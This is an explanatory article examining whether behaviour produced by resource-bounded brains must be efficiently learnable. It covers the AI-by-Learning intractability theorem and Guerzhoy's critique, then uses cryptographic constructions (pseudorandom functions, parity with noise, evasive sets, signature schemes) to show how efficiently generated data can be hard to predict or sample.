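# Must Data Produced by Efficient Physical Processes Such as Brains Be Efficiently Learnable?

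## The argument that bounded brains must produce learnable behaviour

A human brain has a limited number of cells, which signal at a limited speed on a limited supply of energy, and it produces most of what a person says or does within seconds or minutes. Many people infer that human behaviour must be learnable, meaning that a computer program given enough examples and a reasonable amount of time could learn to predict or imitate it. They assume that if a machine with modest resources can produce something, another machine with modest resources can learn it.

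Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that last step. It relies on processes that take little computation to run but, as far as anyone can tell, far too much to learn by observation. For example, a device containing a secret number can produce outputs that an observer without the number could not predict in any feasible amount of computing time. It is an open question whether brains resemble such devices in any respect, and the fact that brains are bounded does not settle it.

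### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises.

1. A physical system with bounded resources produces human behaviour.
2. An efficient computation can simulate any such system, so the distribution of human behaviour is samplable.
3. Samplable distributions are efficiently learnable.

So human behaviour is efficiently learnable.

A *distribution* assigns a probability to each thing that might happen. The behaviour distribution assigns probabilities to pairs, each made up of a situation and what a person does in it. For example, the pair "a stranger asks the time, and the person checks a phone" has a higher probability than "a stranger asks the time, and the person walks on".

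A *sampler* is a procedure that uses coin tosses to produce examples from a distribution with the right frequencies. For example, rolling two dice and adding them samples the distribution of totals, and you can do this without working out that a seven comes up one time in six. A distribution is *samplable* if it has an efficient sampler.

*Efficient* means that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, here the length n of the description of a situation. A procedure that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them when n is 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which at a billion steps a second comes to some 40 trillion years. (The line is a coarse one, since n¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial, but computer scientists have found it a serviceable way to separate the feasible from the hopeless.)

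A *learner* is an efficient procedure that receives examples from an unknown distribution and must then predict or imitate it. An unlucky batch of examples can mislead any procedure, so the usual standard is that the learner must, with high probability, produce a predictor with low error, for example an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The learner may use more examples and time as these requirements tighten, but only polynomially more. Where people vary in the same situation, even the best possible predictor sometimes errs, so the learner's predictor should be compared with that one.

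The obstacle to learning is often computation rather than data. Suppose a process always responds in the same way to the same situation, and a program of m bits would reproduce it. There are at most 2ᵐ programs of that length. A program with an error above α agrees with t independent examples with probability at most (1 − α)ᵗ. The chance that any such program agrees with all the examples is therefore at most 2ᵐ(1 − α)ᵗ, which falls below δ once t reaches (m ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/α. For a program of 1,000 bits, with the 5 per cent error and 99 per cent confidence from above, about 14,000 examples are enough to rule out every program whose error is too high. Finding a program that fits the examples is harder, because trying the candidates one at a time could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that there is always a faster way to find one.

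The claim has to be about a *family* of processes, one of which generates the data, and the learner isn't told which. A single fixed distribution is trivially learnable, because someone could build the answer into the learner in advance and it would need no examples. "Human behaviour is learnable" therefore has to mean that one learner could learn any member of some family that includes the human process, such as all the people who might have existed or all the brains that a certain kind of development could build.

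### Which premise carries the weight

Few scientists dispute premise 1. Premise 2 rests on the strong Church–Turing thesis. The ordinary thesis, which dates from 1936 papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute whatever any mechanical procedure can. The strong version is that a Turing machine that can toss coins can simulate any physical device with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. Quantum computers would probably violate the strong version, and the usual remedy is to let the simulating machine be a quantum computer too.

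The strong thesis is an unproved generalisation about physics, and some people reject it. According to *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), the physicist Roger Penrose holds that human cognition may be a computational process that no Turing machine can carry out. Someone who agrees with Penrose can reject premise 2, though most participants in the dispute accept it.

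Even so, premise 2 is only that a sampler exists, not that anyone has it. To simulate a particular brain, the sampler needs that brain's state as input, including its wiring and stored memories. The learner has none of this data and must work back from situations and responses alone.

The remaining premise, premise 3, is the one in dispute. The standard counterexample is the pseudorandom function, which can be computed efficiently with a secret key but whose outputs look random to any efficient observer without the key. If such functions exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, premise 3 is false as a general law.

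### The AI-by-Learning theorem

The dispute about the human case grew out of an argument over artificial intelligence. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, objects to the expectation that machine learning on human data will soon yield human-level cognition. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) turned this objection into a theorem, writing that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

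Their formal problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is generous to the engineer. There is a finite set B of possible behaviours, and for each situation s a subset B_s of behaviours that a human might show. The engineer can draw examples from the behaviour distribution and may use any learning method. The method must produce an algorithm A, within a set limit on the length of its description, that meets this criterion:

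Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A, in a situation drawn at random, does something a human might do. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If there are 200 possible behaviours and a person might show any of 10 of them, a guess succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The last term, ε(n), is the margin by which A must beat guessing. It can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some polynomial in n. With a margin of 1/n² and n at 100, A must succeed 5.01 per cent of the time. This very low bar for "human-like" makes the result stronger, because if no efficient method can clear it, none can meet a more demanding standard.

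The proof is a reduction, which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a way to draw examples from a distribution and a limit on description length. Given a promise that either some algorithm within the limit is right every time or none does noticeably better than chance, the solver must decide which is true.

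If an efficient method M solved AI-by-Learning, it would give an efficient randomised way to decide Perfect-vs-Chance. We could run M on the examples to get an algorithm A, then count how often A succeeds on fresh examples. In the "perfect" case, A must do better than chance. In the "chance" case, there is nothing to learn, so A succeeds only at the guessing rate. A number of trials proportional to 1/ε(n)², which is polynomial, is enough to tell the two cases apart.

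Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. An efficient M would therefore put NP inside BPP, the class of problems that an efficient randomized algorithm can solve with a small error rate. Most computer scientists think that NP is not contained in BPP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no efficient M exists.

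### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, accepts that the mathematics proves something but disputes what it proves. He says the proof shows that, under standard assumptions, an efficient sampler can produce some functions that the learning systems in question cannot learn. The headline claim was about human behaviour, which is a different claim.

The gap in the argument concerns the distribution of M's examples. The reduction needs M to work on whatever distribution the hard instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and nothing in the proof ensures that this is a distribution of human behaviour. A method that learned human behaviour very well but failed on the contrived distributions could not be used to decide Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction. The theorem rules out only methods that learn every samplable distribution.

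Part of the trouble is the word "intractable". *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* explains the term as needing astronomical resources for all but trivially small inputs, then formally defines it as "NP-hard or worse". These are not equivalent, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. If the usual assumptions hold, no efficient procedure is right on every input, but many or most of the inputs that come up in practice may still be easy. Guerzhoy likewise objects to arguments of this kind in general, because worst-case results do not account for average-case complexity.

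Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of what makes a distribution human, which no theory in cognitive science supplies, and then a proof that such distributions can include the hard instances. A repair would also have to account for the inductive biases of actual learning systems, which are built-in tendencies to favour some kinds of pattern over others and might happen to suit people. Restricting the proof to one kind of behaviour, such as people working through an algorithm with pencil and paper, would still require a definition of that behaviour and an explanation of why it represents the rest.

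A more modest statement of the theorem circulated before the article came out. The Dutch website Neerlandistiek (2024), covering a talk by van Rooij, reported that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The claim is defensible with that qualifier. Anyone who thinks human behaviour is learnable needs to say what the additional assumptions are, and "brains are bounded" is not enough, because the processes that produce the hard distributions are bounded too.

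Van Rooij and Guest have since restated the theorem without the qualifier. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appeared online in June, they write that training systems to scale up to human-level cognition is intractable, and conclude that the sun will die out before anyone creates such a system by machine learning. In the main text, they treat the 2024 proof as settled and do not answer Guerzhoy.

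There is also some evidence against reading the theorem as a description of people. The instances that defeat M must look random to every efficient method, even when a perfect rule lies behind them. Human behaviour as a whole does not look random in this way. Language models trained on human text predict how it continues far better than chance, which would be impossible if efficient procedures could find no patterns in it. This is an inference from one domain at one scale, and van Rooij could fairly reply that success at any fixed n does not refute a result about growth with n. Beating chance also falls far short of learning to a stated accuracy, because a process can be predictable in most respects and still depend on a secret key in one.

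### Three claims that sound alike

Much of the confusion comes from conflating three claims with quite different support. The first is that some efficient processes are unlearnable, which follows from standard cryptographic assumptions and, by another conditional route, from the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. The second is that the human process is unlearnable. This is the headline claim of van Rooij and colleagues, but their proof does not establish it. The third is that the human process is learnable, which is the conclusion of the argument from bounded brains.

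The first claim is compatible with both of the others. It refutes premise 3, which removes the argument's support for its conclusion but doesn't settle whether the conclusion is true. Van Rooij and colleagues wrongly infer that the human process is unlearnable because some efficient processes are. People who reason from bounded brains make the opposite mistake of inferring that the human process is learnable because it is efficient, which would follow only if every efficient process were learnable. Guerzhoy's criticism leaves both conclusions unproved, and he doubts that formal proof will come first in either direction. If anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, he expects this to happen before anyone proves that the system is truly human-level, or even that such a system is possible.

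Guerzhoy does offer a physical argument that gives some reason for optimism. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. Suppose that P ≠ NP, the assumption that some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly, implies that producing such creatures is computationally intractable. Then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP.

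The dilemma counts against the claim that no feasible physical process could produce human-level language. It counts much less against the claim that human behaviour is hard to learn *from examples*. Natural selection produced brains without using examples of human conversation. A process that natural selection can produce may take little computation to run, yet an observer may be unable to infer its internal workings efficiently from its output. The argument from bounded brains therefore needs to replace premise 3 with a property that human brains have, that a gadget with a hidden key lacks, and that an efficient learner could exploit.

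## Why an easily generated output can be hard to learn

Premise 3 is false if pseudorandom functions exist. Cryptographers know how to build one from just a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert. The construction is short, and so is the proof that the pseudorandom function's output cannot be learned.

### From one-way functions to pseudorandom functions

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. If f is one-way and someone picks an input x at random, computes y = f(x) and shows you only y, an efficient procedure has only a negligible chance of finding any input that gives y. A *negligible* chance shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the input length. The usual candidate for a one-way function is the multiplication of large primes. A laptop multiplies two 300-digit primes almost instantly. The product contains all the information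 about the two primes, as Levin (2002) points out in *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover them from it.

A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. A test is a procedure that accepts or rejects a string, and it distinguishes two sources if it accepts strings from one noticeably more often than strings from the other. A generator that turns 128 bits into 256 can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so its output is very far from random. An observer with unlimited time could detect this by trying every seed, but the definition only requires that efficient tests fail.

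Cryptographers build a generator from a one-way function using a *hard-core bit*. This is a bit b(x) that is easy to compute from x but that an observer who sees only f(x) cannot guess noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Levin and Oded Goldreich showed in 1989 how to obtain one from any one-way function. When f is a permutation, meaning that it shuffles its inputs without sending two of them to the same output, a simple generator starts with a seed s, applies f repeatedly, and outputs the hard-core bit at each step. Other one-way functions yield generators too, but they took more work.

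A *pseudorandom function* is a family of functions F_s, one for each hidden key s. Anyone who holds the key can compute F_s(x) efficiently for any x. Without the key, no efficient observer can tell F_s, for a randomly chosen s, from a random function, which assigns an independent random answer to every input. This holds even if the observer chooses the inputs and bases later choices on earlier answers. With inputs and answers of 128 bits each, a truly random function would be impossible to store, because its table would take up about 4 × 10⁴⁰ bits. The pseudorandom function replaces this table with a 128-bit key.

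### The tree construction

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) shows how to build a pseudorandom function from any pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its seed. G₀(x) and G₁(x) are the left and right halves of G(x). The construction uses a binary tree with the key s at the root, where each string x above the leaves has G₀(x) as its left child and G₁(x) as its right child. The bits of the function's input, read in order, give a path down from the root, going left on a 0 and right on a 1. The function's output is the string at the leaf where the path ends.

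Here is a toy generator with 2-bit seeds, small enough to follow by hand:

| Seed | Left half (G₀) | Right half (G₁) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 11 |
| 01 | 00 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 11 | 01 | 00 |

Let the key be 10 and the input 010. The first input bit is 0, so take the left half for seed 10, which is 11. The second bit is 1, so take the right half for seed 11, which is 00. The third bit is 0, so take the left half for seed 00, which is 10. The answer is 10, or in symbols

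F_s(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s))).

Doing the same for the other seven inputs gives the full list of answers, in order from 000 to 111: 00, 10, 10, 11, 10, 11, 11, 01. This toy example is not secure, because anyone could try all four keys. With 128-bit keys and inputs, the tree has about 3 × 10³⁸ leaves, but someone with the key can compute any one answer with only 128 applications of G.

Goldreich and colleagues prove that the leaves look random by altering the tree one level at a time. In the real tree for 3-bit inputs, only the root is random, and the generator computes everything below it. The first alteration fills the level below the root with two fresh random strings and lets the generator compute the rest. The second does the same with the four strings on the next level, and the third with the eight leaves, which makes the function truly random. If some efficient test accepted the real tree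 3 percentage points more often than the random function, at least one of the three alterations must have changed the acceptance rate by a point or more. But each alteration only replaces certain pairs of strings produced by the generator with pairs of random strings. The test could therefore be used to distinguish the generator's output from random strings, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient test can do so.

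The same argument works for 128-bit inputs. There are 128 alterations, so a gap of 3 points guarantees a change of at least about 0.02 points at one of them, which is still noticeable. We don't need to fill the huge lower levels with random strings, because an efficient test queries only a limited number of inputs, and only the paths to those inputs need random strings.

### Turning a learner into a code-breaker

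Suppose an efficient learner existed for pseudorandom functions. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the answer be only the first bit of F_s(x), so that guessing is right half the time. The learner receives random 128-bit inputs with their answers and, with probability 99 per cent, returns a predictor that errs on at most 5 per cent of inputs.

Now take an observer with a sealed box that holds either F_s, for some random key, or a truly random function. The observer can use the learner to find out which:

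1. Feed random inputs to the box, and pass the inputs and answers to the learner.
2. Collect the predictor that the learner returns.
3. Draw 100 new random inputs and compare the predictor's answers with the box's.
4. Guess "pseudorandom" if at least 75 of the 100 agree, and "random" otherwise.

If the box holds F_s, the learner produces a good predictor 99 times in 100. That predictor should agree with the box on about 95 or more of the 100 new inputs, and it almost never falls below 75. If the box holds a random function, its answers to new inputs are coin tosses, unrelated to the examples. No predictor matches more than half of them on average, and the chance of matching 75 or more is about 3 in 10 million. (The new inputs could repeat old ones, but with 2¹²⁸ possible inputs this practically never happens.) So the observer guesses "pseudorandom" about 99 per cent of the time when the box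 holds F_s and almost never when it holds a random function. If the learner is efficient, the whole procedure is an efficient test that tells the two apart. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, so no such learner exists.

The proof also covers weak learners, because a predictor that was right 51 per cent of the time would still let the observer identify the box if the observer tested it on 100,000 new inputs instead of 100. Goldreich and colleagues also let the observer query the box on inputs of its choice, then choose a new input to be tested on. The observer is shown the correct answer and a random string, in random order. Even then, no efficient observer can pick out the correct answer noticeably more than half the time.

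The proof also avoids the worst-case problem that weakens the AI-by-Learning theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. Pseudorandomness is defined for randomly chosen keys, so a learner that succeeded for even one key in a thousand would give the observer a noticeable edge. However, the proof needs a stronger assumption. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, notes that hardness results based on P ≠ NP only limit learners that must express their predictor in a particular form. To show that a class of functions is unpredictable whatever form the predictor takes, theorists have relied on average-case assumptions like those of cryptography.

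This consequence is about as old as the theory of efficient learning, which Leslie Valiant founded in 1984 with the definition of learning that premise 3 relies on. Rivest's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* reports that Valiant used the work of Goldreich and colleagues to argue that no efficient learner can learn all functions with small circuits, even approximately and even if it can ask questions. (A circuit is a network of elementary logical operations, and a small one has polynomially many.) Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) restates the result for predictors of any form, as long as they run efficiently.

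Goldreich and colleagues compared their result to the problem of predicting nature. Their theorem describes a case in which prediction is infeasible even though the laws are simple, we can run any experiments we choose, and an approximate answer would do. Their epigraph comes from Alan Turing's 1950 essay on machine intelligence. Turing had programmed a computer in Manchester to answer any sixteen-figure number with another, using only 1,000 units of storage, and he wrote that he "would defy anyone to learn from these replies" enough to predict further ones. The passage is about whether we could discover the laws of human behaviour, if there were any, by observation.

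### How secure the assumption is

Everything above assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which has been an open question for half a century. If P = NP, the observer could quickly check whether any key fits the box's answers. Some key always fits when the box holds F_s, but almost never when the box holds a random function and the observer has seen enough answers, so the observer could easily tell the two apart.

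The main reason to believe that one-way functions exist is that many people have tried to invert the candidates and failed. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, acknowledged how weak this evidence was for factoring, where confidence rested on not knowing a good method after some twenty years of research. A large enough quantum computer would factor numbers efficiently, so multiplication would not be one-way for anyone who had one, though Levin doubts that such a machine could ever work. The theory does not depend on factoring, because there are many other candidates, and any one of them would suffice if it is truly one-way. Bogdanov and Rosen explain in *Pseudorandom Functions* that pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

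Anyone who keeps premise 3 must therefore assume that one-way functions do not exist, though most computer scientists believe they do, and must accept that nearly all modern cryptography is breakable in principle.

### Parity with noise

A simpler example than pseudorandom functions is a process with a secret string of bits. In each situation, the process receives a random string of the same length, adds up the bits in the positions where the secret has a 1, and reports 1 if the sum is odd or 0 if it is even. One time in eight, it reports the wrong answer. If the secret is 1011 and the random string is 0110, the process adds the first, third and fourth bits, which are 0, 1 and 0. The sum is 1, so the correct report is 1. Recovering the secret from such reports is called *parity with noise*.

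If no reports were wrong, learning would be easy. Each example would be a linear equation in the unknown bits of the secret, and a learner could find a 512-bit secret by solving a little over 512 of these equations with the elimination method from school algebra. That takes about 512³, or 134 million, steps, which a computer finishes in well under a second.

The errors barely reduce the information. A report that is wrong one time in eight still carries

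1 − [⅛ log₂ 8 + ⅞ log₂ (8/7)] ≈ 0.456 bits

about the secret, so roughly 512/0.456, or 1,120, examples hold enough information to fix it. At that point the true secret disagrees with about 140 of the reports, while a typical wrong one disagrees with about 560. Among the 2⁵¹² candidates a few wrong ones might do about as well as the true secret by luck, but some hundreds of further examples make this very unlikely. A learner with unlimited time would then only have to check every candidate and keep the best.

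No efficient learner can check all of the roughly 10¹⁵⁴ candidates. A learner could instead pick 512 examples at random, solve the equations as if every report among them were correct, and check the result against other examples. All 512 reports are correct with probability (7/8)⁵¹², or about 1 in 5 × 10²⁹. At a billion attempts a second, the learner would need some 16 trillion years on average.

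Elimination fails because it adds equations, and each addition makes the result more likely to be wrong. The sum of two reports is wrong 22 per cent of the time, the sum of four 34 per cent, and the sum of eight 45 per cent, which is close to a coin toss. The best-known way around this is an algorithm by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman. It collects a huge number of examples and looks for pairs of situations that are identical over a whole block of positions. Adding such a pair cancels the block, which removes many unknowns at once, so the algorithm needs few rounds of adding.

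For a 512-bit secret, the learner could divide the positions into seven blocks of about 73. After six rounds, each remaining equation has only one block of unknowns. It is the sum of 64 of the original examples and is right about 50.0000005 per cent of the time. Enough of these equations would still reveal the block, but to find matching pairs in every round, the learner needs to store more than 2⁷³ examples, or about 10²². For an n-bit secret, the algorithm's running time grows as 2 to the power of a constant times n/log n, which is only slightly slower than exponential growth.

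Nobody has proved that parity with noise is hard to learn, but cryptographers trust that assumption enough to build pseudorandom generators directly from it. The best predictor, which uses the secret, is right seven times in eight. As far as anyone knows, when the secret is long, no efficient learner can find a predictor that does better than a coin toss.

In both examples, a small amount of data is enough to identify the secret, but finding it takes far more computation. Cryptanalysts have known about this gap since Claude Shannon calculated how much coded text an eavesdropper must intercept before only one key makes sense of it. Rivest gives the formula as the number of bits in the key divided by the redundancy of the language, which is about 2.3 bits per letter for English, so a 128-bit key needs only 56 letters. For the pseudorandom function, about 1,900 examples are enough to single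 out a 128-bit key or a near-equivalent, but trying the keys one by one at a billion a second would take around 10²² years. Collecting more examples doesn't help unless the learner can collect astronomically many.

This is why it is a mistake to move from "there is a simple rule behind the behaviour and we have plenty of recordings" to "we can learn the rule". (The proof concerns prediction. Imitation, where an answer only has to be plausible, is a different task and can be easier.)

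### Would real life set such problems?

Some people will still feel that these examples are beside the point. Hard problems may exist in mathematics, they might argue, but physical processes with limited resources would have to produce them before anyone could encounter them, and that might itself be too hard. The best-known statement of this intuition is Impagliazzo's, that real life would presumably not "solve intractable problems just to give us a hard time".

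Impagliazzo was describing Heuristica, one of five possible worlds that could be ours as far as anyone has proved. In Heuristica, the problems in NP are hard in the worst case but easy on average for any samplable distribution. Hard instances exist, but finding one takes about as much work as solving it. Levin makes the same point with a similar example and concludes that the universe would be too small ever to produce an intractable instance.

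Impagliazzo had doubts even about Heuristica. He follows his remark with "Or is it?", because the time needed to solve a problem there may depend on the time it took to think the problem up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes a day to think up, it takes two more to solve. The second then has three days of work behind it and takes six to solve, so the third has nine days behind it. The total triples with each problem and passes a billion days by the twentieth.

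A version of the intuition does hold, as Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) prove in *Samplability makes learning easier*. Valiant's definition of learning requires the learner to succeed whatever distribution the situations come from, including distributions that no efficient process could sample. A milder definition, due to Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton, requires success only when an efficient sampler produces the situations. They tied learnability under this definition to whether one-way functions exist. Blanc and colleagues show that some classes of functions are impossible to learn efficiently under Valiant's definition but easy to learn under the milder one.

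Their proof uses an *evasive set*, a large set of situations that every efficient sampler almost always misses. The exception is that anyone can write a few members of the set into a sampler, which can then produce them. A sampler of size s has room for about s/n members, where n is the length of a situation. With n = 100 and a sampler of 100,000 logical operations, that is roughly 1,000 members. A set is evasive if efficient samplers hardly ever produce any members beyond about that many.

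We can show that such sets exist by choosing 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) of the 2¹⁰⁰ situations at random. Because the set is chosen independently of the sampler, a sampler that spreads its output thinly over many situations should hit it only about once in 10¹⁵ draws. The probability that any one sampler hits the set much more often is so small that it stays small even when added up over all samplers of the given size. So at least one choice of the set evades them all.

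The class of all functions that output 0 outside the evasive set and any pattern of answers inside it is hard to learn under the strict definition but easy under the mild one. Under the strict definition, the situations may be drawn evenly from the whole set, so a learner that has seen a million examples has a million of the 10¹⁵ answers and can only guess the rest. Under the mild definition, the learner can memorise the answers it has seen and output 0 for everything else. It errs only when an unseen member of the set comes up. This is rare, because a sampler that often produces members must be repeating the same ones, which the learner will soon have seen.

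These functions are too irregular for any efficient process to produce. Blanc and colleagues therefore take the answers on the evasive set from a pseudorandom function instead of choosing them arbitrarily. The resulting functions can be computed efficiently if it is easy to check whether a situation belongs to the set. They conjecture that evasive sets with this property exist. The conjecture would imply P ≠ NP, so a proof is probably far off, but they show that it holds in an idealised setting where every procedure can consult the same random function. If the conjecture is true and one-way functions exist, the new class is hard to learn under the strict definition and easy under the mild one.

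Without the restriction to the evasive set, the same pseudorandom function is hard to learn under the mild definition too. The proof of unlearnability used uniformly random strings as situations, and anyone can produce these by tossing 128 coins. Every string gets an unpredictable answer, so the hardness is not confined to rare situations. The process that answers also needs little computation, since it only applies a generator 128 times, using a key that came from coin tosses.

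Impagliazzo's own paper illustrates this with Minicrypt, another of its five worlds, where one-way functions exist. He imagines Professor Grouse, a teacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem Gauss cannot solve. In Heuristica, Grouse would have to work nearly as hard to find a hard problem as Gauss would to solve it. In Minicrypt, Grouse can pick x, compute y = f(x) for a one-way function f, and ask Gauss for an input that gives y. This is hard for Gauss but easy for Grouse, who started from the solution. Impagliazzo's remark is a good reason to doubt that the world will present us with problems that are hard to find, but it doesn't rule out hard problems produced by a process that already has a key.

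The inputs in the proof need not be random strings of bits, which are nothing like human situations. An observer of a pseudorandom function may choose its own inputs, so the observer in the proof could draw them from any distribution that can be sampled efficiently, including one that mimicked everyday life. The learner would do well on situations that came up repeatedly, by memorising the answers, and no better than chance on new ones. If the details count, people seldom face exactly the same situation twice, so memorising would not help the learner much.

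Some further regularity in the situations or in the responses could make learning easier. Blanc and colleagues call samplability a baseline requirement for real-world distributions, and they want theorists to find out what other structure such distributions have. The benefit of samplability can also be fragile. They prove that for some classes a modest number of examples is enough when the situations come from samplers up to a certain size, but samplers only slightly larger can force the learner to collect exponentially many.

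## Predicting, imitating and passing a test

The proof that pseudorandom functions can't be learned efficiently is about prediction, but people who call human behaviour learnable often mean something looser. A program can write convincing letters without predicting any letter that someone will actually write.

"Learnable" can stand for at least four demands on what the learner produces:

- A *predictor* takes a situation and returns the response, or a good guess at it.
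- An *evaluator* takes a situation together with a response and returns the probability of that pair.
- A *generator* is a sampler that produces fresh pairs with nearly the right frequencies.
- An *imitation* produces pairs that a given judge cannot tell from real ones. The *judge* is whoever tests the imitation against the original, with whatever information and computing power they have.

The usual measure of "nearly" is *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a generator is within 0.05 of the true distribution, then no judge, however well informed, can accept generated and real pairs at rates more than 5 percentage points apart when shown one pair at a time.

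A good predictor is easy to turn into a generator if situations are easy to draw. The generator draws a situation, applies the predictor and outputs both. If the predictor errs on 5 per cent of situations, the distribution of the generated pairs is within 0.05 of the true one. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (Chen, 2026) credits the general result to Sweke and colleagues. They also conjectured the converse, that if no efficient learner can predict a function, none can generate its pairs, but Chen gives a strong reason to doubt this.

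### Choosing the answer before the question

Suppose g is a one-way permutation, that is, a one-way function that only shuffles its inputs. Anyone may know g and run it. A process tosses coins to get a string y, computes x = g(y), and prints the pair (x, y), with x as the situation and y as the response.

Suppose g acts on 2-bit strings and sends 00 to 10, 01 to 00, 10 to 11 and 11 to 01. If the coins give y = 11, then x = g(y) = 01 and the printed pair is "situation 01, response 11". Since g only shuffles the strings, every situation is equally likely. The pairs have the same distribution as if you had drawn x first and then inverted g to find y. With 256-bit strings, printing a pair takes one application of g, while finding the response to a given situation by trial would take about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average. An evaluator is easy to write, because it only has to check whether g(y) equals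 x and return 2⁻²⁵⁶ if so and 0 if not.

In this simple form there is nothing to learn, because the rule is public and fixed. Chen turns it into a learning problem by adding a hidden string r that differs between members of the family. Each input is now a string t and a bit b. If b is 0, the answer is the parity of the bits of t in the positions where r has a 1, as in parity with noise but without the noise. If b is 1, the answer is the same parity computed on g⁻¹(t), the string that g sends to t.

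A learner can therefore find r by elimination from the examples where b is 0. Knowing r gives the right answer on half of all inputs. On the other half, the answer is a hard-core bit of g, so no efficient predictor can be right on much more than three-quarters of inputs overall. The generator also learns r, but it does not have to predict the hard-core bit. When it needs a pair with b = 1, it draws a string, computes the parity of that string, and prints g of the string as the input. Its output has exactly the right distribution.

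Chen's theorem holds relative to an oracle, meaning that every procedure, including the predictor, can consult g as a black box. It also assumes that one-way permutations exist, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

A brain can't use this trick on the situations it meets, because those situations come from the world and the brain has to work forwards to a response. So if human responses are hard to predict, it must be because the learner lacks something the brain has. An imitator can sometimes use the trick, though. If it is allowed to steer the conversation, it can pick topics for which it already has the answers, which is easier than answering whatever a judge asks.

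### Learning to sample

A distribution can also have an efficient generator but no efficient evaluator, or the reverse. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, trace this point to a 1994 paper by Kearns and colleagues and a 1996 paper by Naor. Pseudorandom generators are an example of the first case. A procedure that stretches 128 random bits into 256 is an efficient generator. Every string it can print has a probability of at least 2⁻¹²⁸, and the remaining 256-bit strings, which are the vast majority, have probability 0. An efficient evaluator would therefore let anyone distinguish the procedure's output from random strings by checking whether a string's probability is above zero, which would contradict pseudorandomness.

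Kalavasis and colleagues study a learner that sees random members of an unknown set of strings from some family. It must return a sampler whose output is close, in total variation distance, to a uniform draw from the whole set. Repeating the examples is not enough, because a thousand memorised strings are a negligible share of a set of 2¹²⁸. The paper builds on earlier work by De, Diakonikolas and Servedio. They show that an efficient learner exists when membership depends on a weighted vote of the bits reaching a threshold, but that the task is infeasible under cryptographic assumptions when the votes may depend on pairs of bits.

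They then construct a family for which learning to sample is easy, but *online learning* is infeasible if one-way functions exist. An online learner receives strings one at a time, in an order that an opponent chooses. It guesses whether each string is a member and is then told the answer. It must make only polynomially many mistakes in total.

The family adapts a construction by Avrim Blum that uses the tree behind the pseudorandom function. Each leaf has a string that records the leaf's position and, for every left turn on the path to it, the value of the right child that the path skipped. In the toy tree with key 10, the string for leaf 010 records 01, the value of the root's right child, and 11, the value of leaf 011. Applying the generator to 01 gives the values of leaves 100 to 111. Anyone with this string can therefore compute the value of every leaf further to the right, but in a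 secure tree they learn nothing about leaves 000 and 001. The unknown set consists of the strings whose leaf value ends in 1.

To sample from the set, a learner keeps the leftmost example it has seen, picks random leaves to the right of it, computes their strings, and prints those that belong. About 90 examples are enough to miss at most 5 per cent of the set with 99 per cent confidence, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 1 per cent. In the online game, an opponent can start at the right-hand end and work leftwards, so that each correction gives the learner no information about the next leaf and it has to keep guessing. The difficulty depends on this order, because an efficient learner can also predict membership when examples come at random. The family therefore separates sampling from online prediction but not from prediction in Valiant's sense.

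Learning to sample is itself infeasible for another of their families, which relies on digital signatures. A signature scheme gives a user a secret key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Kalavasis and colleagues use schemes in which each message has exactly one valid signature. They assume that an observer who has seen signatures on any feasible number of random messages cannot sign a new one. The set to be learned consists of every message paired with its valid signature under some public key.

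Suppose a learner could, with probability 2/3, learn to sample from such sets to within a distance of 1/4. A forger could collect signatures on random messages, give them to the learner, and draw one message-signature pair from the sampler it returns. If the learner has succeeded, the pair is valid and new with probability almost 3/4. The forger therefore signs a new message about half the time, which contradicts the assumption that the signatures are hard to forge.

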